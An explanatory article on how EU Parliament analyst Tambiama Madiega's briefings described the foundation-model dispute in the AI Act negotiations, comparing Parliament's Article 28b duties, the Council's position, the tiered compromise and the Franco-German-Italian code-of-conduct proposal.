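# Tambiama Madiega's account of the foundation model dispute in the EU AI Act negotiations

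## Who Tambiama Madiega is and what he wrote on the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The text then needed the agreement of the European Parliament, which the public elects, and the Council, which represents the national governments. They reached a provisional deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

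In the last weeks of bargaining, negotiators still disagreed about what to require of companies that make foundation models. These are AI models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks, such as the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Parliament wanted binding duties for all foundation models, while France, Germany and Italy preferred a code of conduct. The negotiators agreed on rules that become stricter above a set amount of training computation.

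Tambiama Madiega followed the AI Act for the European Parliament's research service. Members who were not part of the negotiations could check their progress in his briefings and status pages. These are short and dry, and he revised some of them several times, so what he told Members about foundation models depends a good deal on the version.

### An analyst inside Parliament

Madiega is a policy analyst at the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS). He works on digital topics: e-commerce, telecoms and internet regulation, and intellectual property, according to *Tambiama Andre Madiega*, a short OECD biography for a network of parliamentarians. He holds a doctorate in law from the European University Institute in Florence. In September 2021, before foundation models became an issue, he co-wrote an EPRS paper on regulating facial recognition.

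The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) writes for Members, their staff and Parliament's committees, and in *About EPRS* it promises them "independent, objective and authoritative analysis". Its analysts publish papers on every substantial proposal at each stage of its passage. They also maintain the Legislative Train Schedule, a public website with a status page for each file. Madiega did both jobs for the AI Act in the Members' Research Service, one of four directorates listed in the European Parliament's *DG for Parliamentary Research Services*. A separate directorate handles impact assessment, so his task was to explain the file to Members, and colleagues there appraised it.

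His papers carry a standard disclaimer. In *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), EPRS describes the document as background material for Members and staff, makes the author solely responsible for the content, and states that any opinions in it "should not be taken to represent an official position of the Parliament". Quotations in which Madiega writes that Parliament "wants" something are therefore his descriptions of a position that Parliament adopted elsewhere in its own words, and Parliament has not endorsed them. The disclaimer also makes him responsible for what he leaves out, although the two-page format must explain some of the omissions.

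### Risk categories built on use

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by how people use them. Madiega's *Artificial intelligence act*, the June 2023 edition of his main briefing, lists the four risk levels.

| Risk level | What falls in it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation; exploitation of vulnerable groups; social scoring by public authorities; real-time biometric identification by police in public places | A ban, with limited exceptions for the police use |
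| High | Safety components of products such as cars, lifts and medical devices; systems in eight listed areas, among them education, employment, law enforcement and border control | A conformity assessment before sale, plus requirements on risk management, testing, training data, human oversight and cybersecurity |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition | Duties of transparency |
| Low or minimal | Everything else | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

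The rules for facial recognition, for example, depend on how it is used. The ban covers police who scan a public square in real time, unless an exception applies. Similar technology at a border post is lawful once it has passed a conformity assessment. For most high-risk systems outside existing product-safety law, the company would carry out that assessment itself.

A foundation model fits badly into such a table because it has no particular use when it leaves its maker. Suppose one company trains a language model and a second company, the downstream provider, builds a recruitment tool on top of it. The second company would be selling a high-risk system and would be responsible for its data and robustness. But the first company would have much of the information the second needed, and the proposal did not clearly oblige the first company to do anything. Madiega reports a similar complaint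 from the European Enterprises Alliance, that firms offering general-purpose models could not tell what their obligations would be once a customer put a model to a high-risk use. Madiega's *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (2023) cites scientists who warned that classifying systems by intended purpose would create a loophole, since the Act would cover the applications but not the underlying models.

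In the same note he states that the Commission's text had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, but he does not explain why. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT took EU legislators by surprise in 2023. This is only part of the explanation, because the technology already existed when the Commission drafted its proposal. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier large language model that Madiega himself mentions, in 2020. The drafters probably lacked both a mass product to draw their attention to the technology and a risk scheme that could accommodate it. The Council partly filled the gap in December 2022, when it proposed requirements for general-purpose AI through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission writes after a law has passed.

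### Trilogues, and the five of 2023

Parliament and the Council must adopt an identical text, and they usually agree on one in trilogues, which are closed meetings between negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The EU Treaties do not mention trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), an EPRS briefing by a colleague of Madiega's, traces the practice to the early 1990s and counts 973 meetings in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. The average was a little over three meetings for each file that went through trilogue, while the AI Act took five.

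A rapporteur, the Member in charge of a file, leads Parliament's team, which also includes "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei of the Socialists and Democrats and Dragoş Tudorache of the liberal Renew group. The country that holds the Council presidency negotiates for the governments, and Spain held it from July to December 2023. Both sides work from a four-column table that shows the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council, and any compromise reached so far. Staff settle what they can in technical meetings and pass the rest to the politicians.

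To make concessions beyond its mandate, the presidency must ask the Permanent Representatives Committee, made up of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, for a revised one. A government that dislikes the direction of a negotiation can therefore object between meetings without attending them. A deal reached in trilogue is provisional until each institution formally approves it, as the Council of the European Union's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains. Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 and the Council did so in May.

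Madiega gives the trilogue months as June, July, September, October and December 2023. The presidency's note to the ambassadors of 24 November 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has exact dates:

- 14 June, immediately after Parliament's vote on its position. The institutions set out their priorities and gave their staff a broad mandate to work on the whole text.
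- 18 July. They agreed some of the less controversial parts and most of the chapter on support for innovation.
- 2–3 October, in Strasbourg. They endorsed more of the easier provisions, but talks on which systems count as high-risk were inconclusive.
- 24 October, in Brussels. They took up high-risk classification again and looked for common ground on foundation models, without agreeing on the latter.
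- 6 December, in Brussels, then still to come, with foundation models among twelve topics for decision.

The last meeting ran for more than 37 hours. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reports that negotiators reached the deal around midnight between 8 and 9 December, which is why accounts differ on the date.

The presidency's list has no September trilogue. The Council of the European Union's note of 25 September 2023, which has the same title as the November one, lists only two trilogues by then. It also records ten technical meetings since 18 July, and Madiega may have meant some of these. The Council's dates are the better ones to use. In the September note, the presidency was already marking foundation models in red, its colour for provisions that needed a political decision. After the October trilogues, the negotiators had six weeks left to make that decision.

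### The texts in date order

Madiega's main briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, has four editions under one reference number. EPRS updates briefings of this type at key stages of a law's passage. Madiega's other texts appeared between the four editions.

- November 2021: Madiega (2021), *Artificial intelligence act*, first edition, introduces the Commission's proposal while Parliament is still waiting for its rapporteur's draft report.
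- February 2023: a Legislative Train status page, which survives as a copy in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on a European approach for Artificial Intelligence*, tells readers how far the file has got. It mentions general-purpose AI once, in a list of the Council's changes, and foundation models not at all.
- March 2023: *General-purpose artificial intelligence* explains the technology behind ChatGPT and the calls to bring it within the Act. The European Parliament's own publication page dates it to 30 March.
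- June 2023: *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act*, two pages long, prepares Members for the plenary vote.
- June 2023: the second edition of the main briefing records the result of that vote and sets out the positions with which each side entered the trilogues.
- October 2023: the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a later version of the status page, reports negotiations under way.
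- December 2023: the European Parliament's *Generative AI and watermarking* covers techniques for labelling AI-made content, which the newly agreed Act would probably require.
- March 2024: Madiega (2024), *Artificial intelligence act*, third edition, describes the political agreement just before Parliament's final vote.
- September 2024: Madiega (2024), *Artificial intelligence act*, fourth edition, describes the law in force.

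The October 2023 status page is easy to misdate. It has "10.2023" at its head and Madiega's name at its foot, followed by the words "As of 15 December 2024". The text dates from October 2023, more than a year before the date in the footer, because it stops at that month's trilogue and describes the negotiations as ongoing. The Act was not yet law at that time.

The current version of the European Parliament's online page *Artificial intelligence act* lists Maria Niestadt as its author, not Madiega. Much of its wording matches his, including a sentence about "protracted negotiations" that also appears in his September 2024 briefing, but it is safer to credit him only with what he signed. The page also gives the date of Parliament's final vote as March 2023 in one place and, correctly, as March 2024 in another.

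The main briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, has a similar but smaller problem. Its EPRS blog page is dated 18 November 2021, but the text is the fourth edition, updated on 2 September 2024. In the overview of the June 2023 edition, Madiega dates the Council's position to December 2021, a year too early, though he gives the correct date later in the document.

### How to read a neutral briefing

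Madiega does not tell Members of the European Parliament how to vote, but he chose what to put first, which terms to use and what to leave out, and readers can check those choices.

The clearest example of ordering is in the March 2023 note, where Madiega reports four academic proposals for handling general-purpose AI in the Act. He opens with Helberger and Diakopoulos, who proposed a separate risk category with its own legal obligations, and ends with Engler and Renda, who suggested soft commitments such as a voluntary code of conduct. All four appear under the heading of academics who favour including these models in the law, and nobody in the note argues for leaving them out. A Member who read only this note would have thought the live question was how to regulate the models. The order may only reflect the sequence in which he read the papers, and it would be a stretch to infer a preference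 from it. In the June briefing he added a warning that overly strict duties on foundation models could harm investment in Europe, but he did not say whose warning it was.

His terminology also changed. In March 2023 he classed ChatGPT and similar tools as "artificial general intelligence", a term many researchers reserved for hypothetical systems with a roughly human range of abilities. By June he was writing "general-purpose AI" and using "foundation model" as the term Parliament wanted to define in law. In 2024 he followed the final Act and wrote "general-purpose AI model", so a search of his texts for "foundation model" will miss much of what he wrote about the outcome. A search for "code of conduct" will turn up two kinds of code that differ from the arrangement France, Germany and Italy later proposed: the voluntary codes in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which were meant for systems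 outside the high-risk category, and the stopgap codes for generative AI that he mentions in June 2023.

Madiega's omissions are harder to interpret. In June 2023 he gave Parliament's demands on foundation models a long paragraph. The September 2024 edition reduces Parliament's whole position to a mention of "substantial amendments", but keeps some two pages of reactions to the 2021 proposal. Lack of space alone does not explain that choice, though a briefing on a finished law has less reason to cover bargaining positions in detail. Madiega says in an endnote to the June edition that the section on stakeholders offers only "a flavour of the debate", so a lobby group's absence from it is weak evidence of anything. The October 2023 status page could not have covered the three governments' joint push, which came in November, but timing does not explain its omission from the 2024 editions.

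## Parliament's position: binding duties for every foundation model

### The March 2023 paper

Madiega's first paper on foundation models came out eleven weeks before Parliament voted to regulate them. He uses "general-purpose AI" and "foundation models" interchangeably for models trained on a broad set of unlabelled data, which developers can adapt to different tasks with little further training. Developers get them as open-source releases or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a company's software send requests to a model that stays on its maker's computers. He writes that many companies already use these models as infrastructure for their own services. Much of the later argument depends on this point, because the company that serves the public may be unable to inspect the model it relies on.

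He expects large benefits, such as new kinds of search engine, help for programmers, drug design, and medical knowledge for developing countries that are short of experts. The only figure he gives is an estimate by the research firm Gartner that investment in generative AI had passed $1.7 billion.

Madiega gives more of the paper to the risks, which he traces to the models' size, opacity and potential to develop abilities their makers did not intend. Language models can repeat stereotypes, endanger personal data, make disinformation campaigns more efficient and lead users to trust them too much. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, still produced subtly false text despite its engineers' efforts. He also raises copyright, liability and the effect on jobs. Most of these harms come from tools that people were already using. He mentions in one sentence, without giving the reasons, that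 AI experts had called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

On regulation, he reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. The academics he cites disagreed about how:

- Helberger and Diakopoulos, besides their separate risk category, wanted monitoring of systemic risks on the model of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
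- Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted the Act to concentrate on specific high-risk applications, with duties on transparency, risk management and non-discrimination. They would have extended the Digital Services Act's content rules, such as procedures for reporting illegal material, to general-purpose AI.
- Küspert, Moës and Dunlop asked for rules that would last, and that took account of open-source releases and different business models.
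- Engler and Renda, who favoured soft commitments, would also have discouraged companies from offering API access for high-risk uses.

Parliament ended up closest to Helberger and Diakopoulos, with a separate set of legal duties for the models themselves.

### Three summaries of one position

Madiega's two-page note on Parliament's position is dated 7 June 2023, a week before the plenary vote. He writes "Parliament wants", but the note describes a report that only two committees had adopted, by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Madiega then reused the passage on foundation models almost unchanged in the second edition of his main briefing. He changed "wants to impose" to "imposes", although Parliament could not impose the duties without the Council's agreement.

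In both June texts, Madiega writes that companies that make foundation models would have to guarantee "robust protection" of health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to assess and mitigate risks, meet "some design, information and environmental requirements" and register their models in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content, prevent illegal content and publish information about copyrighted training data. All providers would give downstream companies the information they needed to comply with the Act.

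The European Parliament status page of October 2023 has a much shorter version. Madiega keeps the opening sentence about robust protection, the "stringent transparency obligations" for generative models and the information for downstream providers. He cuts risk assessment, registration and the explanation of the transparency obligations. The page links to the June texts, so a Member could still find the detail. But negotiators took up foundation models that month, and anyone who read only the page then would have learned very little about what Parliament was asking for.

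### Article 28b, duty by duty

Article 28b of the text the European Parliament adopted set out duties that a provider would have had to meet before putting a foundation model on the market.

| Duty in Article 28b | June 2023 texts | October 2023 status page |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks before and throughout development, with methods such as the use of independent experts; document the risks that remain | Kept as "assess and mitigate"; no mention of experts or remaining risks | Dropped |
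| Use only datasets under appropriate data governance, including checks on sources and possible biases | Dropped | Dropped |
| Reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and show this by evaluation and extensive testing | Reduced to "some design" requirements; no mention of testing | Dropped |
| Apply standards for saving energy and resources, once these exist; make consumption measurable | Reduced to "environmental requirements" | Dropped |
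| Write technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers; keep the documentation for ten years | Kept, without the ten years | Kept, without the ten years |
| Set up a quality management system | Dropped | Dropped |
| Register the model in an EU database | Kept | Dropped |
| Generative models: meet the Act's transparency duties | Kept | Kept, without detail |
| Generative models: build in adequate safeguards against illegal content | Kept, in stronger words | Dropped |
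| Generative models: publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of copyrighted training data | Kept, as "information" | Dropped |

The missing duties on data and testing matter most. They would have affected how a company chooses its training material and decides that a model is ready, which the phrase "some design requirements" doesn't convey. Even a short summary could include both. A brief post on the committees' text in Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, listed data governance and the required levels of performance and safety, though it omitted other duties, including the quality management system and the safeguards against illegal content.

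In two places Madiega makes the duties sound stricter than they were. Article 28b would have imposed a duty about process, requiring a provider to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks. It contained no separate obligation to ensure "robust protection" of rights or democracy, as Madiega puts it. The dispute's closest wording to his is in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, which describes a high level of protection as the aim of the whole Act. The difference matters more in October, when that sentence was most of what remained. Madiega also writes that providers would have to design models "to prevent generation of illegal content", while Article 28b required adequate safeguards in line with the state of the art.

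He errs in the other direction on open source. In all three texts, he tells Members that the Act would largely exempt free and open-source AI components. Parliament's text includes such an exemption, but the next sentence excludes foundation models from it, and Article 28b repeats that the duties apply to models under open-source licences. Parliament's official summary of the vote also mentions the exemption but not the exclusion of foundation models. A Member who relied on Madiega or the summary could have concluded that a company could avoid the rules by publishing its model openly.

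### What "layered approach" means

Madiega uses the phrase "layered approach" without defining it, but Parliament's definitions make the layers clear. They separate foundation models from general-purpose AI systems, which he had treated as one thing in March. A foundation model is the underlying model, while a general-purpose AI system is one that people can use and adapt for many applications its designers did not specifically intend. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a foundation model, and ChatGPT is a system that runs on such a model. Madiega blurs this distinction in June by giving ChatGPT as an example of a generative foundation model.

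Parliament proposed different rules for each kind of product. General-purpose systems would come under broad principles for all AI, such as human oversight and transparency. A company that modified one so substantially that it became high-risk would take over the provider's duties, and the original provider would have to give it documentation and technical help. Foundation models would have the general duties listed in Article 28b. Generative models would have those duties and the three extra ones at the end of the table.

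None of these duties depended on how powerful a model was. The same duties would have applied to GPT-4 and a small company's language model, as long as both met the definition. The European Parliament excluded only pre-trained models with a narrower range of uses, because it considered them easier to interpret and so less unpredictable. Parliament's "layered" approach therefore differed from the "tiered" approach that the Spanish presidency took up in the autumn, which would have put heavier duties on the most powerful models.

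Parliament's text included a kind of compute threshold, which Madiega does not mention, but crossing it would not have placed any further duties on a company. The text defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold". It required a new AI Office to publish guidelines on where that threshold lay and to keep a record of known large training runs. Developers would also have had to state the computing power and training time used for a model when they registered it.

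### The Council's position of December 2022

The Council had unanimously adopted its position six months earlier. In the June note, Madiega gives its treatment of general-purpose AI only half a sentence, writing that the Council would "impose some requirements" through implementing acts. On the October status page, he writes only that the Council "adds new provisions" for systems with many possible purposes. This leaves out the main difference from Parliament, which is that the Council had not yet decided what the requirements would be.

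According to the Council of the European Union's note of 25 November 2022, certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but only through an implementing act. The Commission would first consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment, then specify in the act how the requirements applied. The governments chose this route so that they would "keep the final say".

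Madiega's wording reflects a second difference that he does not point out. The Council regulated systems, while Parliament also regulated the underlying models, even before anyone had built them into a product. In its note of 28 November 2023, the Council presidency described the two approaches as focused on different parts of the value chain but apparently driven by the same concerns. This reading was convenient for the presidency, which needed to merge the two approaches, but it was also fair, since both sides wanted to divide responsibility more evenly between the companies involved.

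The German digital industry association Bitkom (2022) also objected to the Council's version, arguing that such a central question should not be left to the EU's administration, given the possible consequences for companies. Parliament's version largely addressed that complaint by putting the duties in the law itself, but companies would still have had to wait for technical standards to learn what level of safety or predictability was "appropriate".

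### Who can fix a model, and who pays

The strongest argument for putting duties on the developer is that nobody else can carry them out. Suppose the firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model finds through testing that the tool marks down applicants who mention a career break. The firm can filter some of the results, but it cannot find out which training data caused the problem or retrain the model. If the developer then changes the model behind the API, the firm's test results no longer apply to the product it is selling.

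In its recitals, the European Parliament justified binding duties by citing the downstream provider's "lack of control" over the model's development and the resulting imbalance of power. Where a developer sells access through an API, Parliament wanted it to keep cooperating with customers for as long as the service lasted, unless it gave them what they needed to comply alone. Parliament argued that small firms often cannot secure such help by contract because they face "take-it-or-leave-it" terms. It proposed to make unfair terms of this kind unenforceable against them when they buy components for high-risk systems. Reuse also strengthens the case for binding duties, because a fault in one model can reappear in every product built on it.

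The argument is weaker for risks that depend on use. A developer cannot know everything its customers will do, so Article 28b covered only "reasonably foreseeable" risks. BusinessEurope, a federation of European employers' organisations, complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It was commenting on the Council's text, but the complaint applies better to Parliament's, which would have regulated models before they had a particular use. Parliament answered that the duties it proposed did not amount to treating foundation models as high-risk. It also conceded that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed. Developers would therefore have had to demonstrate qualities such as interpretability and corrigibility (roughly, how well people can understand and correct a model)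 before there was an agreed way to measure them.

The other objection was cost. In the European Parliament briefing of June 2023, Madiega's warning about over-regulation and investment covered small and medium-sized enterprises as well as foundation models. He gives no estimate of what Article 28b would cost. He cites an estimate by the Centre for Data Innovation, which he describes as representing large online platforms, that the Commission's 2021 proposal would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. But that proposal had no duties for foundation models, and he notes that other economists dispute the figures. The worry about small developers does not depend on them, because documentation, outside evaluation and a quality management system cost money however few customers a company has, and so weigh more heavily on a start-up than on Google.

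Parliament's text offered small companies several kinds of relief. They would get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under official supervision, and lower fees for conformity assessment. The Commission would review their compliance costs regularly, and authorities would consider a company's size when setting fines. Most of this would have helped firms that build on other companies' models more than firms that train their own. The lower fees, for example, applied to a procedure required for high-risk systems but not for foundation models. Article 28b did allow some experimentation in how a provider set up its quality management system, and Parliament called the duties "proportionate", which might have led regulators to expect less of a small company. But Parliament did not exempt small developers from the duties, whereas the Council's text included some limited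 derogations for smaller companies.

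## The choice in late 2023: tiers or codes of conduct

No known text by Madiega discusses this choice. The second edition of his main European Parliament briefing appeared in June 2023 and the third in March 2024, where he covers the months between with the words "protracted negotiations". The European Parliament status page of October 2023 does not mention the tiers that were then circulating, and no version from the following three months has been found. The summary of his December briefing on watermarking for the European Parliament does not mention the dispute either. The record of the dispute therefore comes from negotiating papers, lobbying documents and the press, and there is no known basis for attributing a view of it to Madiega.

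### Three tiers

The idea of tiers seems to have come from the Commission, although most accounts attribute it to the Spanish presidency. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) reports that the Commission made the proposal verbally at the trilogue of 2–3 October. Developers would follow good practices such as documentation and testing for all foundation models, and some models would also undergo evaluation or outside audits. Open Future, a think tank that works on open technology, relied on a newsletter that quoted the French outlet Contexte. But a Parliament official later gave TIME a similar account, adding that the Commission was responding to the Council's worry that Parliament's rules were too broad.

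By 17 October the presidency had a version with three tiers. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, and two other companies described it a week later in a joint statement with an industry association, European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023):

- **All foundation models.** Developers would document the model and its training, evaluate it against benchmarks and record the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
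- **"Very capable" foundation models,** which the law would define by the computing power used in training. Vetted outsiders would also red-team these. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, adds that negotiators were considering independent audits and a strong risk-mitigation strategy.
- **General-purpose AI systems in wide use,** which the law would define by their number of registered business or retail users. The statement gives no duties for this tier.

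The first two tiers are based on a model's capability, while the third is based on how many people a finished product reaches. A fairly modest model could be used in a chatbot with millions of users, and a very capable one could have hardly any customers.

The presidency planned to reach only a common understanding at the trilogue of 24 October. In its note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union describes the proposals as "landing zones" and gives no draft wording. Staff would write a text after the trilogue, and the governments would then approve a mandate for 6 December. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported progress at the meeting, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that a deal on tiers had initially seemed likely.

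The tiered approach appealed to both sides because the heaviest duties would fall on a handful of companies, most of them American. Parliament could keep binding rules, and the governments could protect their start-ups. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society, a nonprofit, that about ten providers would fall into the "very capable" category, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. People familiar with the talks told Gulf News that negotiators had backed extra constraints on the biggest systems, but that the agreement was preliminary and unwritten. Morgan Lewis (2023), another law firm, noted after the trilogue that the criteria for a "high impact" model remained undefined. It is easier to agree on stricter rules for the most powerful models before deciding which models those are.

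### What Parliament gave up

Taylor Wessing points out that Parliament, by accepting tiers, abandoned its plan for rules that covered all foundation models. Article 28b would have required every developer to reduce foreseeable risks, check its training data and register its model. Under the tiered approach, as the European AI Forum summarizes it, the duties for ordinary models were limited to documentation and testing. A small developer would have had to identify and record its model's problems, but not necessarily address them.

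Under the presidency's plan, Parliament would in return have got outside testing of the most capable models. Article 28b had mentioned independent experts only as one possible method of assessing risk, so for perhaps ten companies the plan was stricter than what Parliament had asked for in June. Whether this was a good trade depends on whether danger rises with capability. The risk that a model helps somebody carry out a cyberattack probably does, but the risk of bias may not, since a small model trained on poor data can be more biased than a large one.

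### The meeting of 10 November

On 5 November the presidency turned the October outline, which had given governments only vague landing zones, into a draft with an enforcement system. According to *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the Commission could demand access to a model during an investigation, would have to use red teams to test "high-impact" models, and could order a company to comply or impose sanctions. The timing suggests that the draft hardened the opposition, though France, Germany and Italy had already begun to distance themselves from the presidency's approach.

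Five days later, at a technical meeting, France and Germany asked for the approach to be withdrawn, and Parliament's team reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German Member and shadow rapporteur Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing. He was evidently more hopeful by the time he said this, the following Wednesday. Parliament's reaction is understandable because it had already given up uniform duties in exchange for tiers, and two governments now wanted to drop the tiers too.

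Accounts differ on who objected. IAPP says two governments did, while Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) also includes Italy. That post appeared on 5 December, after Italy had signed a joint paper with the other two, so its author may have assumed from the later alliance that Italy had also objected at the meeting.

France, Germany and Italy would have needed only one more country to block the law in the Council. A qualified majority there requires 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, and the three have nearly half the population between them. *AI Act* (2023), from the German news service Table.Media, predicted that statutory rules for foundation models would not win a qualified majority.

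### The non-paper of 18 November

Eighteen days before the trilogue, Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative in a non-paper, an informal document that commits nobody. The non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, welcomes the presidency's efforts to find a compromise but rejects the central element of that compromise. The three governments argue from the premise that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". On that premise, the law could cover general-purpose AI systems, which people actually use. For foundation models, they oppose "un-tested norms" and propose "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could draw on principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process.

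The arrangement would have worked roughly like this:

1. Every developer would publish a model card, a document that explains how a model functions and what its limits are. It might give the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming.
2. An AI governance body could help to write guidelines and could check how developers applied them.
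3. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.
4. Nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the code's transparency requirements during an observation period, and did not correct the breaches, the EU could then set up a system of sanctions, after an impact assessment.

Only the model card is "mandatory", and a company that failed to publish one would at first risk nothing worse than bad publicity. The governments also cite Article 69 of the draft Act as a template, and that article dealt with voluntary codes. The fourth step has a gap as well, because the governments wanted the codes to secure models against abuse, but only breaches of transparency could lead to sanctions. A developer could publish an honest card about an insecure model without risking sanctions.

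They dismiss the two-tier approach in a single sentence, without giving a reason, which is odd because tiers would have spared most small European developers the heavier duties. According to IAPP, France and Germany argued that home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral would suffer. The ambitions of such companies may partly explain the dismissal. A company that hopes to catch up with OpenAI expects to cross any threshold eventually, and would face the heavier duties just as it became competitive.

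Some of the press misreported the position that the three were opposing. Brussels Signal (2023) reported that in June Parliament had wanted to make the code of conduct obligatory only for prominent providers. Parliament had actually voted to put duties for every provider in the law itself.

### What the companies wanted

Cédric O, a former French minister for the digital economy and a co-founding adviser to Mistral, advocated for the company. He wrote that Parliament's rules amounted to a ban on European large language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. Mistral, founded in May 2023, then had eighteen people and had raised €105 million within four weeks.

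The best version of this argument is that American developers already had products, revenue and legal departments when the EU began to write its rules, while their European rivals had little besides investors' money. Rules that looked neutral could therefore have preserved the Americans' lead and left Europe dependent on foreign models, whose makers it would find harder to influence. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, likewise told diplomats and industry representatives from the three countries that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home.

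Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, doubted this would happen. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that "European applications built on top of American foundation models" were much more likely. If he was right, most European AI companies would be customers of the big developers and would benefit from binding duties on those developers. The governments' case depends heavily on how many European companies they expected to build foundation models, as Mistral had.

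In the October statement, Aleph Alpha and its co-signatories accept a multi-tiered approach in principle, even though Aleph Alpha's government was about to oppose binding rules. They object to using computing power to define the tiers, arguing that the amount of computation has no bearing on a model's risk, that any fixed figure would need constant updating, and that companies could easily get round it.

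The second of these points is sound, because as training methods improve, a developer can get the same abilities from less computation. But the signatories also claim that computation and capability do not correlate at all. This is generally wrong, because developers had been making their models more capable largely by using more computation to train them. The signatories also state that the measure relates to ordinary processors (CPUs) and not to graphics chips (GPUs), but developers train large models mainly on GPUs.

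The signatories' counter-proposal based developers' duties on how open their models were. All developers would document their models, red-team them internally and cooperate with the authorities. Those that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Developers of closed models would also need external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. This would have suited European companies that published their models, especially as the signatories allowed exceptions for business secrets. Even so, Aleph Alpha had signed a proposal for compulsory outside audits of closed models less than four weeks before its government proposed a code with no sanctions.

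The American companies also disagreed with one another. Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models. Google (2023) argued that any extra tier should depend on how a model performs in tests, not on computation, user numbers or training data, and wanted to leave the details of those tests to "voluntary codes or similar fora". Google compared the presidency's approach to inspecting how a manufacturer builds a car instead of crash-testing it. The comparison is fair, but a crash test needs an agreed procedure and a pass mark, and foundation models had neither in 2023.

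Corporate Europe Observatory presents this as a lobbying victory. It counts 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 with industry and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Meta also sent governments a 134-page table of suggested amendments in the format the negotiators used. The figures are good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of influence, because France and Germany had their own industrial reasons to resist binding rules.

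The group notes that Microsoft adapted its position to the tiers in a paper of 13 October, four days before the press reported on them, and infers that the company had inside knowledge. This inference is weak, because Open Future had already written about the Commission's two-tier proposal on 3 October. Microsoft may well have had good sources, but it could also have learned about the tiers from public information.

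### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

The bargaining reflected a disagreement about where the risk comes from. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* describes two camps. One wanted the law to apply only to products on the market, while the other wanted to regulate the whole chain of production, including foundation models, which it compared to wholesale components in telecoms.

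The three governments sided with the first camp, and their reasoning is strong. The same model can write birthday poems or rank job applicants, and only the second use can keep somebody from getting a job. Regulators who know the use can specify what has to be accurate, for whom, and to what degree, but if they see only the model, they have to ask whether it is "safe" in general, which may have no useful answer.

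On the other side, the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, argued that some risks are inherent in the model and that small downstream companies cannot fix them. The governments' position is harder to defend in cases of misuse. If somebody uses a model to write malicious software, rules on use would apply to the criminal, who would ignore them. There may be no downstream company involved, in which case the developer is the only business that could have made the misuse more difficult.

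In their non-paper, the governments partly admitted that models themselves carry risk. They wanted model cards to cover bias and red-teaming, and codes to protect models against abuse, and these issues exist before anyone builds a product on a model. Their stronger argument was that the EU did not yet know how to write good law about that risk.

### Do duties need sanctions from the start?

Google thought the risk lay in the model but still opposed binding rules. It proposed judging models by their capabilities and leaving the tests to voluntary codes.

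The case for waiting is that nobody could yet say what compliance would look like, and Parliament had conceded that expertise in assessing models was lacking. A fine for failing to meet an undefined standard is arbitrary, and companies that fear such a fine tend to produce paperwork. Under a code, companies could try different methods, and legislators would see during an observation period which ones worked.

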